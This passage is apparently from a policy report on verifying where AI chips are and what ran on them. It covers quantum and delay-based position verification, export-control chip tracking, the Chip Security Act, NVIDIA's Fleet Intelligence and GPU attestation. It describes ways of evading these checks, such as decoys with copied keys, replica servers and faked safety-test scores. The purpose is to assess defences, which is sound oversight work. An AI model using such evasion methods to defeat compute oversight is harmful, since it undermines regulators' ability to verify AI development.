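A delay measurement can still be useful evidence. A single device cannot carry out this attack without accomplices, and they have to be in the right places. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that two verifiers can confine the accomplices to an egg-shaped region that contains both verifiers. The region may be too large to identify a building, but a regulator may only need to know the country.

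Position verification becomes possible under stronger assumptions. Chandran and colleagues mention giving each device tamper-proof hardware containing a secret nobody can copy. Accomplices would then have to relay questions to the real device, which adds delay.

One way to prevent cheating assumes that cheaters have limited storage. One verifier broadcasts a burst of random data too large to store, and another sends a short key, timed so that both reach the claimed position together. The key determines which parts of the data go into the answer. A device at that position can pick out those parts as the data arrives, but an accomplice closer to the first verifier receives the data before the key and can't store all of it until the key arrives.

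*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, calls this setting "relatively hard to justify in practice". *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) says the security proofs also needed a restriction on how cheaters could combine the information they received. For an audit, it is more practical to assume that hardware holds a secret nobody can copy, although the regulator then has to trust the hardware.

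### Quantum position verification

The attack requires each accomplice to keep a message and also forward it. Quantum physics can prevent this because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In the simplest scheme, one verifier sends a qubit, a unit of quantum information such as the polarisation of a particle of light. The other verifier sends the basis, the setting the device must use to measure the qubit. Measuring in the wrong basis can give a random answer and spoil the qubit. An accomplice who receives the qubit before the basis must either keep it or send it on.

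Buhrman and colleagues proved that accomplices who share no entanglement have at most about a 0.89 probability of passing each round of this scheme. Entanglement is a link between particles that makes their measurement results correlate even when they are far apart. Without it, the accomplices' chance of passing 100 successive rounds is less than one in 100,000.

But the same paper proved that accomplices with enough shared entanglement can break any such scheme. They use teleportation, which transfers a quantum state using entanglement and an ordinary message. Teleportation had already broken several early schemes, including some that the physicist Adrian Kent and others had studied as "quantum tagging" since 2002. According to *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015), the best version of the general attack known by then needed a number of entangled pairs that grows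 exponentially with the size of the protocol's messages.

Researchers therefore try to make cheating harder. In many recent designs, both verifiers send strings of random bits, and the device uses them to calculate the measurement basis. Longer strings force the accomplices to share more entanglement, while an honest device still handles one qubit at a time.

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) reported a partial test that used one measurement basis. Three fuller experiments followed in 2026: the one by Kavuri and colleagues, one by Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*), and one by Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*).

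| Experiment | Distance | Result | Cheats it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | Honest device passed 326 of 335 runs | Those with almost no shared entanglement |
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers 2 km apart | Position accurate to within 75 m | Those with limited entanglement |
| Kon and colleagues | Device about 60 m away | Position certified from 22 minutes of data | Those who repeat one attack every round, with limited computing |

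Kavuri and colleagues' design does not require anyone to trust the quantum equipment. Each run lasted two or four minutes and gave cheats at most one chance in 2^64 of passing. The device had to be in a region 4.53 times smaller than an ordinary protocol with the same delays could establish. However, the guarantee holds only if cheats have no more than about 1/250 of the entanglement that the experiment's own source produced in each trial. Two pairs of particles from a similar source would be enough to break the version tested. The team calculates that 229-bit challenges from each verifier, with six times as many trials, would force cheats to use more quantum resources than the experiment did.

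Fan-Yuan and colleagues used 40 challenge bits in total and laser pulses instead of single photons. They sent the bits through hollow fibre because a few milliseconds of ordinary network delay would add hundreds of kilometres to the uncertainty. Looking up the measurement basis took 117 nanoseconds, in which light travels 35 metres, so this step accounts for nearly half of the 75-metre uncertainty.

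Kon and colleagues, at JPMorganChase and the quantum-networking company Qunnect, used commercially available parts in a system that gave cheats at most a 1% chance of passing. The device being tested creates pairs of entangled photons and sends one of each pair to a verifier, so photons lost on the way do not weaken the security. Such losses limited the distance in most earlier designs. In *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman (2026) proved that another design can tolerate any amount of transmission loss, with error rates up to 3.7%, against cheats with limited entanglement.

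None of these systems is ready to verify a data centre's location. Kavuri and colleagues expect longer distances to need line-of-sight radio or laser links, because buried cables rarely run straight. Passing the test also shows only that someone made a quantum measurement at the stated place, so a developer could install the photon detector in Norway and run its AI hardware elsewhere.

### Landmarks and calibration on the internet

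Measuring delay over the internet verifies location much less precisely, but it works with ordinary servers. It can also correct the databases used to estimate a machine's location from its internet address. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) cites a finding that 194 of 6,042 relays in the Tor anonymity network were in a different country from the one such a database listed.

Most protocols follow similar steps:

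1. Each landmark pings servers at known places to learn how delay relates to distance in its part of the internet. This is calibration.
2. The landmark pings the device many times.
3. It keeps the shortest round-trip time, because congestion can only add delay.
4. It converts that time to a distance, and the protocol combines the distances from all the landmarks.

Calibration helps because signal speeds vary between internet routes. Kohls and Diaz give a range of 0.22 to 0.67 times the speed of light, so a round trip of ten milliseconds could mean a distance of 330 km or 1,000 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) reports that servers with a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds were about 400 to 1,500 km away, while the physical limit for fibre would allow 3,000 km. A landmark can therefore halve its estimate of the maximum distance by using the farthest server it has measured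 at each delay instead of the fibre limit.

This improvement assumes that the device's connection is no better than those of the servers used for calibration. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which considers the method for enforcing export controls, warns that a private fibre link could carry signals faster than expected by avoiding congestion and detours. A regulator should therefore keep the calibrated estimate, which a determined owner might beat, separate from the physical limit set by the speed of light.

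Combining landmarks narrows down the position. Suppose a landmark is 300 km from the claimed location, and its measurement shows that the device is at most 400 km from the landmark. Sheng and colleagues calculate how far the device could be from the claimed location in a given direction as

R = √(D² − L² sin² a) − L cos a,

where D is the measured limit (400 km), L is the landmark's distance from the claimed location (300 km), and a is the angle between the chosen direction and the direction pointing straight away from the landmark. The device could be 100 km beyond the claimed location (a = 0°), 265 km to either side (a = 90°), or 700 km back towards the landmark and past it (a = 180°). A second landmark 300 km away on the opposite side, with the same measured limit, would cut the 700 km to 100 km.

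Landmarks should surround the claimed location, because a device anywhere else is then farther from at least one landmark than the claimed location is, and its owner cannot remove the extra delay. In VerLoc's simulations, 95% of the failed checks in Spain involved landmarks lying mostly in one direction, compared with 20% in Romania, which is closer to the middle of the continent. Norway could have a problem similar to Spain's, because it has open sea to the west and north.

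### CPV, VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc

Client Presence Verification (CPV), which Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot published in 2015, uses three landmarks that form a triangle and tests whether a device is inside it. Its errors are therefore false acceptances and false rejections, rather than distances in kilometres. CPV estimates the delay in each direction separately, because halving the round-trip time is misleading when the outward and return routes differ.

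In VerLoc, the machines in a network, called nodes, measure signal delays to one another instead of relying on trusted landmarks. A random beacon assigns each node's measurement partners, so dishonest nodes cannot choose their own. Each node sends 200 pings to each partner and publishes the shortest time. Anyone can search for the location that best fits the published times. VerLoc also gives each node a confidence score, based on how many of its measurements imply a plausible signal speed.

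Kohls and Diaz tested a simplified version on 943 European nodes of Nym, an anonymity network. The median error was 60 km, but the mean was 178 km because some estimates were far off. The true errors may differ, because the researchers had no independent record of where the nodes were and instead compared their estimates with the centre of the town each operator had named.

In simulations covering 15 European countries, not including Norway, VerLoc had a median error of 103 km and identified the right country 92% of the time. It was wrong about the country in about one case in 12, which is too often for a regulator to settle the dispute on this evidence alone.

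The researchers also simulated networks of 1,000 nodes in which some nodes lied about their locations and falsified measurements to match:

| Malicious nodes | False locations accepted | Honest nodes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 23 |
| 250 | 0 | 58 |
| 300 | 3 | 105 |

As the share of malicious nodes grows, VerLoc begins to reject honest nodes before it accepts many false locations. Kohls and Diaz conclude that it can withstand about 20% malicious nodes. But their study put those nodes in random places and left a full analysis of carefully chosen positions to future work. Malicious nodes can improve their chances of being accepted by claiming locations in small countries or near borders.

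BFT-PoLoc is also designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks. The landmark and the device both sign every ping, so others can check the exchange later. In each direction from the claimed location, the protocol discards the tightest distance limits, up to the share of landmarks that may be dishonest. The remaining limits determine how far the device could be from the claimed location. Discarding measurements makes the result less precise, but it prevents a few dishonest landmarks from shrinking the region where the device could be to fit a false claim.

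BFT-PoLoc gives the largest error consistent with the measurements. With 450 landmarks, this maximum was under 100 km for about 45% of honest devices and under 1,000 km for about 95%. VerLoc's 60 km is a typical error, so it is not directly comparable. The maximum would be more useful to a regulator who needs to rule out another country, though for many devices it would be too large to do so.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the device cannot be farther away than this maximum. The proof assumes that honest landmarks never underestimate a distance, so it depends on calibration. Dishonest landmarks can also distort the calibration by lying about their own locations. To counter this, the protocol removes the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay, but that can also remove honest measurements over unusually fast routes. The researchers compensate by increasing the remaining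 distances, by a factor of 1.2 in one example.

### GoAT and the location of a file

GoAT, a 2021 design by Maram, Bentov, Kelkar and Juels, uses public timestamping servers as landmarks to locate a stored file. Like Roughtime servers, they sign the time for anyone who asks, so they need no arrangement with the file's owner.

The company storing the file first gets a signed time from a server. That reply determines which parts of the file the company must read to calculate an answer, so the company cannot prepare the answer in advance. The company then sends a hash of the answer to the same server and gets a second signed time. Between the two times, one message travels from the server to the company and another travels back, so a short gap limits how far the file can be from the server.

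This method suits an audit because the signed times remain as evidence, but the gap between them must be accurate to within milliseconds. If a server gives the time only to the nearest second, a single exchange provides almost no information about location, because light could circle the Earth several times in a second.

A developer could use such a proof to show that a copy of a checkpoint was near Oslo on 3 March. The proof would not show where other copies were, or that a machine in Norway had run the model.

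### Helium and payment for claimed locations

Helium is a wireless network that pays people in cryptocurrency to run small radio hotspots, with rewards that depend partly on where the hotspots are. Owners stated the locations themselves, and the network checked each hotspot's stated location against reports from other hotspots that received its radio signals.

The check was weak when one person or a group of friends controlled several hotspots, because those hotspots could claim false locations and supply matching reports about one another. Helium resorted to a denylist, which cut off rewards to hotspots it suspected of cheating. Sheng and colleagues cite Helium as an example of a service whose participants have a reason to hide their locations.

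Distance measurements can be abused in the same way if whoever makes the claim also controls the landmarks. In the Norway dispute, measurements from the cloud provider's own servers would add little evidence beyond the provider's claim, because it could falsify the delays as well as the location.

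## Verifying where AI chips are

Most of the practical work on locating AI hardware has come from export enforcement. In 2022, the US government began limiting sales of high-end AI chips to China and some other countries. Whether a sale is legal therefore depends partly on where the chip ends up, which the original seller often cannot track. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and somebody can divert it at any step.

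Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers must extrapolate from schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US chip export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. Remote checks appeal to policymakers because they need few inspectors. The US think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China.

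AI chips also suit location checks better than most machines do. Only a handful of companies design them, advanced chips already contain a secret key that can sign replies, and an export regulator usually needs to know only which country a chip is in.

### Three ways to locate a chip

In 2024, Brass and Aarne compared the options in a report for IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weaknesses |
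|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The chip finds its own position, for example by GPS, and reports it | About 3 to 100 m | Spoofing is easy, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre |
| Radio-based | The chip reports which cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or similar transmitters are in range | About 50 to 500 m | It relies on insecure public systems and usually needs an extra antenna |
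| Delay-based | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs a network of secure landmarks |

Brass and Aarne favor delay-based verification because it is the hardest of the three methods to fake, though it is also the least precise. How much resistance to faking matters depends on who owns the chips. GPS might be enough to supervise a large American company that fears being caught. A front company that will spend money to cheat but still wants to avoid detection requires a more secure method, and Brass and Aarne expect delay-based checks to deter most owners of this kind. A government that doesn't mind getting caught could probably defeat the checks, though it would have to keep paying to do so.

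Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, which still involves several unsolved problems. For the easier task, the regulator sets a time limit for the chip's reply. A chip that replies too slowly remains unverified, so its owner gains nothing by adding delay.

One case study uses real internet delays between data centres. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between them. At 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. In the second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. The longer delay gives the regulator a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove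 that the chip is in China.

The Tokyo result depends on the assumption about fibre. If signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest physically possible, the same measurement would give a limit of about 1,400 km, and part of north-eastern China is within that distance of Osaka. Brass and Aarne tested this stricter limit on real measurements and thought it might fail to clear honest owners' chips more than half the time. To avoid both problems, a regulator needs landmarks closer to the chips.

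Internet routes cause false alarms too. In their data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. They estimate that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world for export enforcement. Regions far from restricted countries, such as South America and Australia, would need only a few each, but East Asia might need one for each major city or subregion.

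Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the idea has since worked on the H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent study is *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips that owners send in by mail, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

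Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The team compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads, since a suspicious delay doesn't show what is in the building.

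Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell that a chip is in Oslo rather than Sweden, but not which building it is in.

Feldgoise and colleagues expect location checks to help BIS by producing leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter unknowable. They also think the method's shortcomings significantly limit its value and have received too little attention.

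A chip can reply to a landmark only when it is installed, powered and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that landmarks cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, so nobody would detect a diversion while it was happening. Chips in a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet cannot reply either. Attackers could also break into the landmarks themselves. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km.

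Proposals differ on who should operate the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set them up, which is practical because manufacturers also control the chips' software. CSET would have an independent company certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A manufacturer's own landmarks might reveal problems with sales it profits from, so CSET's arrangement would give outsiders better evidence. BIS has no such certification system yet.

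CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose among methods during a trial period rather than impose pings immediately. BIS could then require whichever method worked best.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, but the 2024 report does not contain the annual one.

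The earlier report estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though it describes these figures as extremely tentative. Fifty landmarks would therefore cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years. That range roughly matches the 2024 total.

At the same prices, $2.5 million a year would pay for 385 to 1,250 servers, and $12.5 million for at least 1,900. The newer estimate therefore implies either a far denser network or much more expensive landmarks, perhaps because of security and staff. Avellar and Grunewald don't break down the total, so it's unclear which. A denser network would be more accurate and cause fewer false alarms, so the two estimates probably describe systems of different quality.

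Even the highest cost figure is small compared with the value of the chips. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and it seems a weaker objection to the method than the ways of evading it.

### Decoys and fingerprints

A ping locates whatever device holds the chip's key, so a decoy with a copied key can answer from the approved data centre while the real chip runs in another country. A smuggler has physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with that access.

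Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, which a suitable program can reveal. Before a sale, the manufacturer would run the program on each chip and store the results as fingerprints. Afterwards, a landmark would request a new run, time the chip's reply, and compare the result with the stored fingerprints.

For each check, the landmark gives the program a new random number, called a seed, that changes its result. The owner cannot guess the next seed. If the fingerprint were always the same, the owner could record the first answer and replay it from anywhere.

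In the version Tee and Happel tested, parts of the chip race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 chips through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two.

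Tee and Happel's program identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the program can tell 24 chips apart when nobody is trying to cheat. A manufacturer would have to distinguish many thousands. They have also not yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, ageing and changes of temperature.

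Timing is a harder problem because each run of the fingerprint calculation takes about 2.9 seconds, and a landmark measures the run and the signal's journey together. An owner who finished the calculation 1% sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km over fibre. Ordinary variation between runs has a similar effect, because the landmark has to allow for it. A fingerprint that takes seconds can help to identify a chip, but it can support a claim about location only if its run time is extremely consistent and nobody can shorten it. Tee and Happel say that proving this would take repeated attempts to break the system.

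### Dummy servers and chip registries

Decoys can also fool physical inspections. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The research group Epoch AI values the NVIDIA chips involved at $2.5 billion. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors came to look for them. The defendants allegedly showed the inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

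Visual inspections and signed replies from chips cover each other's weaknesses. Requiring a signature exposes replicas that look real, and an inspection can reveal that someone is signing with a copied key where there are no servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, and suggest that a sample of powered-on chips prove their identity with their keys. They also want inspectors to check the credentials of visitors and staff against a list submitted beforehand.

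Neither kind of check is much use unless the regulator knows which chips should be there. A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Mobile networks use a similar system. Every phone has a unique number, and networks can refuse phones reported stolen.

A registry also makes it harder to fake a chip's location. The chip has to appear to be in its registered place, not just somewhere legal, so IAPS expects that smugglers would need chips registered close to where they intend to use them. A registry would therefore help less between Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are only about 100 km apart, than between distant countries. It would also let the regulator identify which chip had failed to reply and investigate it.

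CSET proposes making one body responsible for tracking each chip's intended location, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each owner could assume that someone else was responsible for reporting a missing chip.

With a registry, BIS could also pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would be difficult if the chip were in another country. They argue that this would not disrupt data centres much, since one study of 1,056 GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year anyway. They rate the method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. Avellar and Grunewald accept that an owner could send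 in a replica or move a serial number to another chip, so embassy staff would have to know how to spot both.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for managing data centres. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. NVIDIA says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

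According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool combines delay measurements with telemetry, the data that servers send about their own operation. Avellar and Grunewald say the tool measures the delays against servers run by NVIDIA. The company also plans to keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

The announcement followed months of pressure over smuggling, much of it about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners. On 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. Senators repeatedly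 asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

NVIDIA has left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the tool. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date for the requirement. NVIDIA's statement on the tool also omits the margin of error, how often chips must report, and what happens to a provider whose chips fail a check or stop answering. The statement mentions no independent party that could confirm the measurements.

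The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it leaves out established cloud companies and businesses that run their own chips. The 100,000 GPUs in the system amount to less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Owners who volunteered for an optional tool were probably not the ones diverting chips, so making it compulsory for neoclouds should produce more useful leads. As evidence in a dispute, however, the results have the weakness that CSET wanted to avoid, because the company that sells the chips also runs the system that checks them.

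### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a company policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The feasibility condition seems to exclude experimental ideas such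 as fingerprinting.

The bill does not require pings. The Commerce Department could choose them, which could lead to a worldwide landmark network, or it could accept periodic on-site audits. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could also accept statements from the companies themselves.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations suggest this concern is realistic. The Commerce Department would decide whether to set stricter rules.

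Supporters stress that the bill is flexible and limited. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, answers NVIDIA's warning about backdoors and kill switches by quoting the bill. Under the quoted clause, nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. This addresses the fear that the government would impose such features. The group describes them as prohibited, but the clause does not stop companies from adding them by choice. Brass and Aarne had already suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day use chips that switch themselves off when they cannot verify their location.

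The industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA decided to require its own tool, which makes it difficult to argue that basic checks are infeasible. It still seems fair, though, to call those checks untested against a determined smuggler.

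Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the burden of tracking would fall on law-abiding companies, which would have to install unproven systems and deal with false alarms, while smugglers carried on through shell companies and resellers. It also warns that tracking could create new security threats. The delays Brass and Aarne measured between honest data centres strongly support the point about false alarms. The claim that tracking would barely affect smugglers is less convincing. A reseller can use paperwork to hide that a chip went to China, but the chip would still have to respond quickly to a landmark from the wrong country or fail to respond. Brass and Aarne compare imperfect checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it.

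Supporters of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, lawmakers were considering adding three chip bills to it, including the Chip Security Act.

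On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and negotiators expected to release the combined text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act appears to be one of the three. On 5 December, Chris McGuire, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Congress would probably pass three chip measures by the end of the year. No US law yet requires AI chips to verify their location, and the final wording could differ from the committee's.

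### What a chip's location tells an auditor

Suppose a chip in the Norway dispute replied to an independent landmark in Oslo on 3 March, and the reply placed it within 50 km of the city. If nobody had copied the chip's key, the regulator would have good evidence that this chip was in Norway at that moment. A series of replies before and after would make it unlikely that the developer had moved the chip between them.

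The replies would not show that the chip was doing anything. It could have sat idle while a chip in another country ran the safety test. They would not identify the customer either, because people can rent chips from abroad. A company in Shanghai can train a model on a chip that stays in its approved data centre in Malaysia. The US government responded to this kind of renting in November 2026 with a rule that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, stops China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy.

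Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. Their methods for checking use are weaker than those for location. They give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. Such an audit could reveal that a customer used far more chips than it declared, but not which model the customer trained on them.

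Chip locations might hint at the kind of work being done if they showed thousands of chips operating together, since large training runs need large clusters. Brass and Aarne consider this inference impractical when the margin of error is more than several kilometres. With an error of at least 32 km, a regulator could not distinguish one large cluster from many small, unrelated ones around the same city.

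Location evidence is more useful for disproving a developer's claim about a test than for confirming it. Suppose the developer's records say that particular chips in Norway ran the test on 3 March. If landmarks show that those chips were in Texas that day, the regulator knows that the records are wrong about the place or the chips. If landmarks show that the chips were in Norway, the regulator still needs evidence that they ran the stated test on the stated model, such as a signed record from the machine of the software loaded on it.

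## Hardware attestation: tying a record to a machine and its software

Neither a timestamp nor a quick reply to a landmark shows which program produced a test report. The developer in the Norway dispute could have run a different test on the right chip, or typed in the scores by hand and had them timestamped. Attestation addresses this gap by having a hardware component sign a statement about its own identity and the software loaded on the machine.

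### Attestation step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines common terms for the process. The machine that describes itself is the attester, and its description is the evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and gives the result to a relying party, which in the Norway dispute would be the regulator. The manufacturer usually vouches for the machine's ability to produce sound evidence and publishes reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce.

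A typical attestation works like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system before running that, and the operating system can do the same for an application. These hashes are the measurements.
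3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
4. The machine signs the nonce together with its measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values.

An altered program could falsely report that it is unaltered, so another program has to measure it before it runs and store the result where the measured program can't change it. Nothing measures the first code to run, so the verifier has to accept the manufacturer's word that nobody can alter that code.

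If the developer replaced the test program with one that raises every score, the new program's hash would not match the reference value, and the verifier would reject the evidence. A match shows only that the machine loaded the expected program, which could still have bugs or measure the wrong thing. RFC 9334 likewise leaves open what counts as a "good" state for a system.

The measurements may not identify the model either, because a program can load a model's weights after start-up. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), the report on Intel's protected machines has a 64-byte field that the software inside can fill in. That is enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the weights. Attested training and evaluations need some way like this to include the hashes of models and data.

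### Attesting a GPU together with its host processor

Measuring a program at start-up is of little use if the machine's operator can alter the program's memory a minute later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the operator and can attest to what is running. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three jobs that one company might otherwise do. In a cloud service, the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

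Cloud providers commonly use TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator doesn't have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV.

AI models do most of their calculations on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with this protection in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from patents, presentations, source code and experiments.

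The GPU's protection works only alongside a protected virtual machine on the host processor, where the program that loads the model and collects its answers runs. Attestation therefore has to cover both:

1. The host processor starts the protected virtual machine and can sign a report on its software.
2. A checking program inside the virtual machine collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
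3. The checking program asks an online NVIDIA service whether the certificates are still valid.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as its firmware or configuration.
5. The checking program downloads signed reference values from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service.

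The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because the operator controls the connection between them.

An outside verifier can then check the host processor's report. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists the usual checks: that the signature comes from a genuine Intel processor, that the processor's security components are at the required level, and that the virtual machine's measurements are as expected. If those measurements cover the program that checked the GPU, the verifier can rely on that program's result. RFC 9334 describes the same arrangement in a large network router, where one module collects evidence from the others and reports on all of them.

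Outsiders have to take much of NVIDIA's design on trust. Gu and colleagues found that only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source. NVIDIA's patents and a presentation on the design name different parts of the chip as the one that produces the attestation report. The researchers also read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control area while the protection was on. Almost all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what those locations are for. At the time of the study, the protection did not work across several H100s, so it could not be used for large training runs.

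### Clocks outside the protected area

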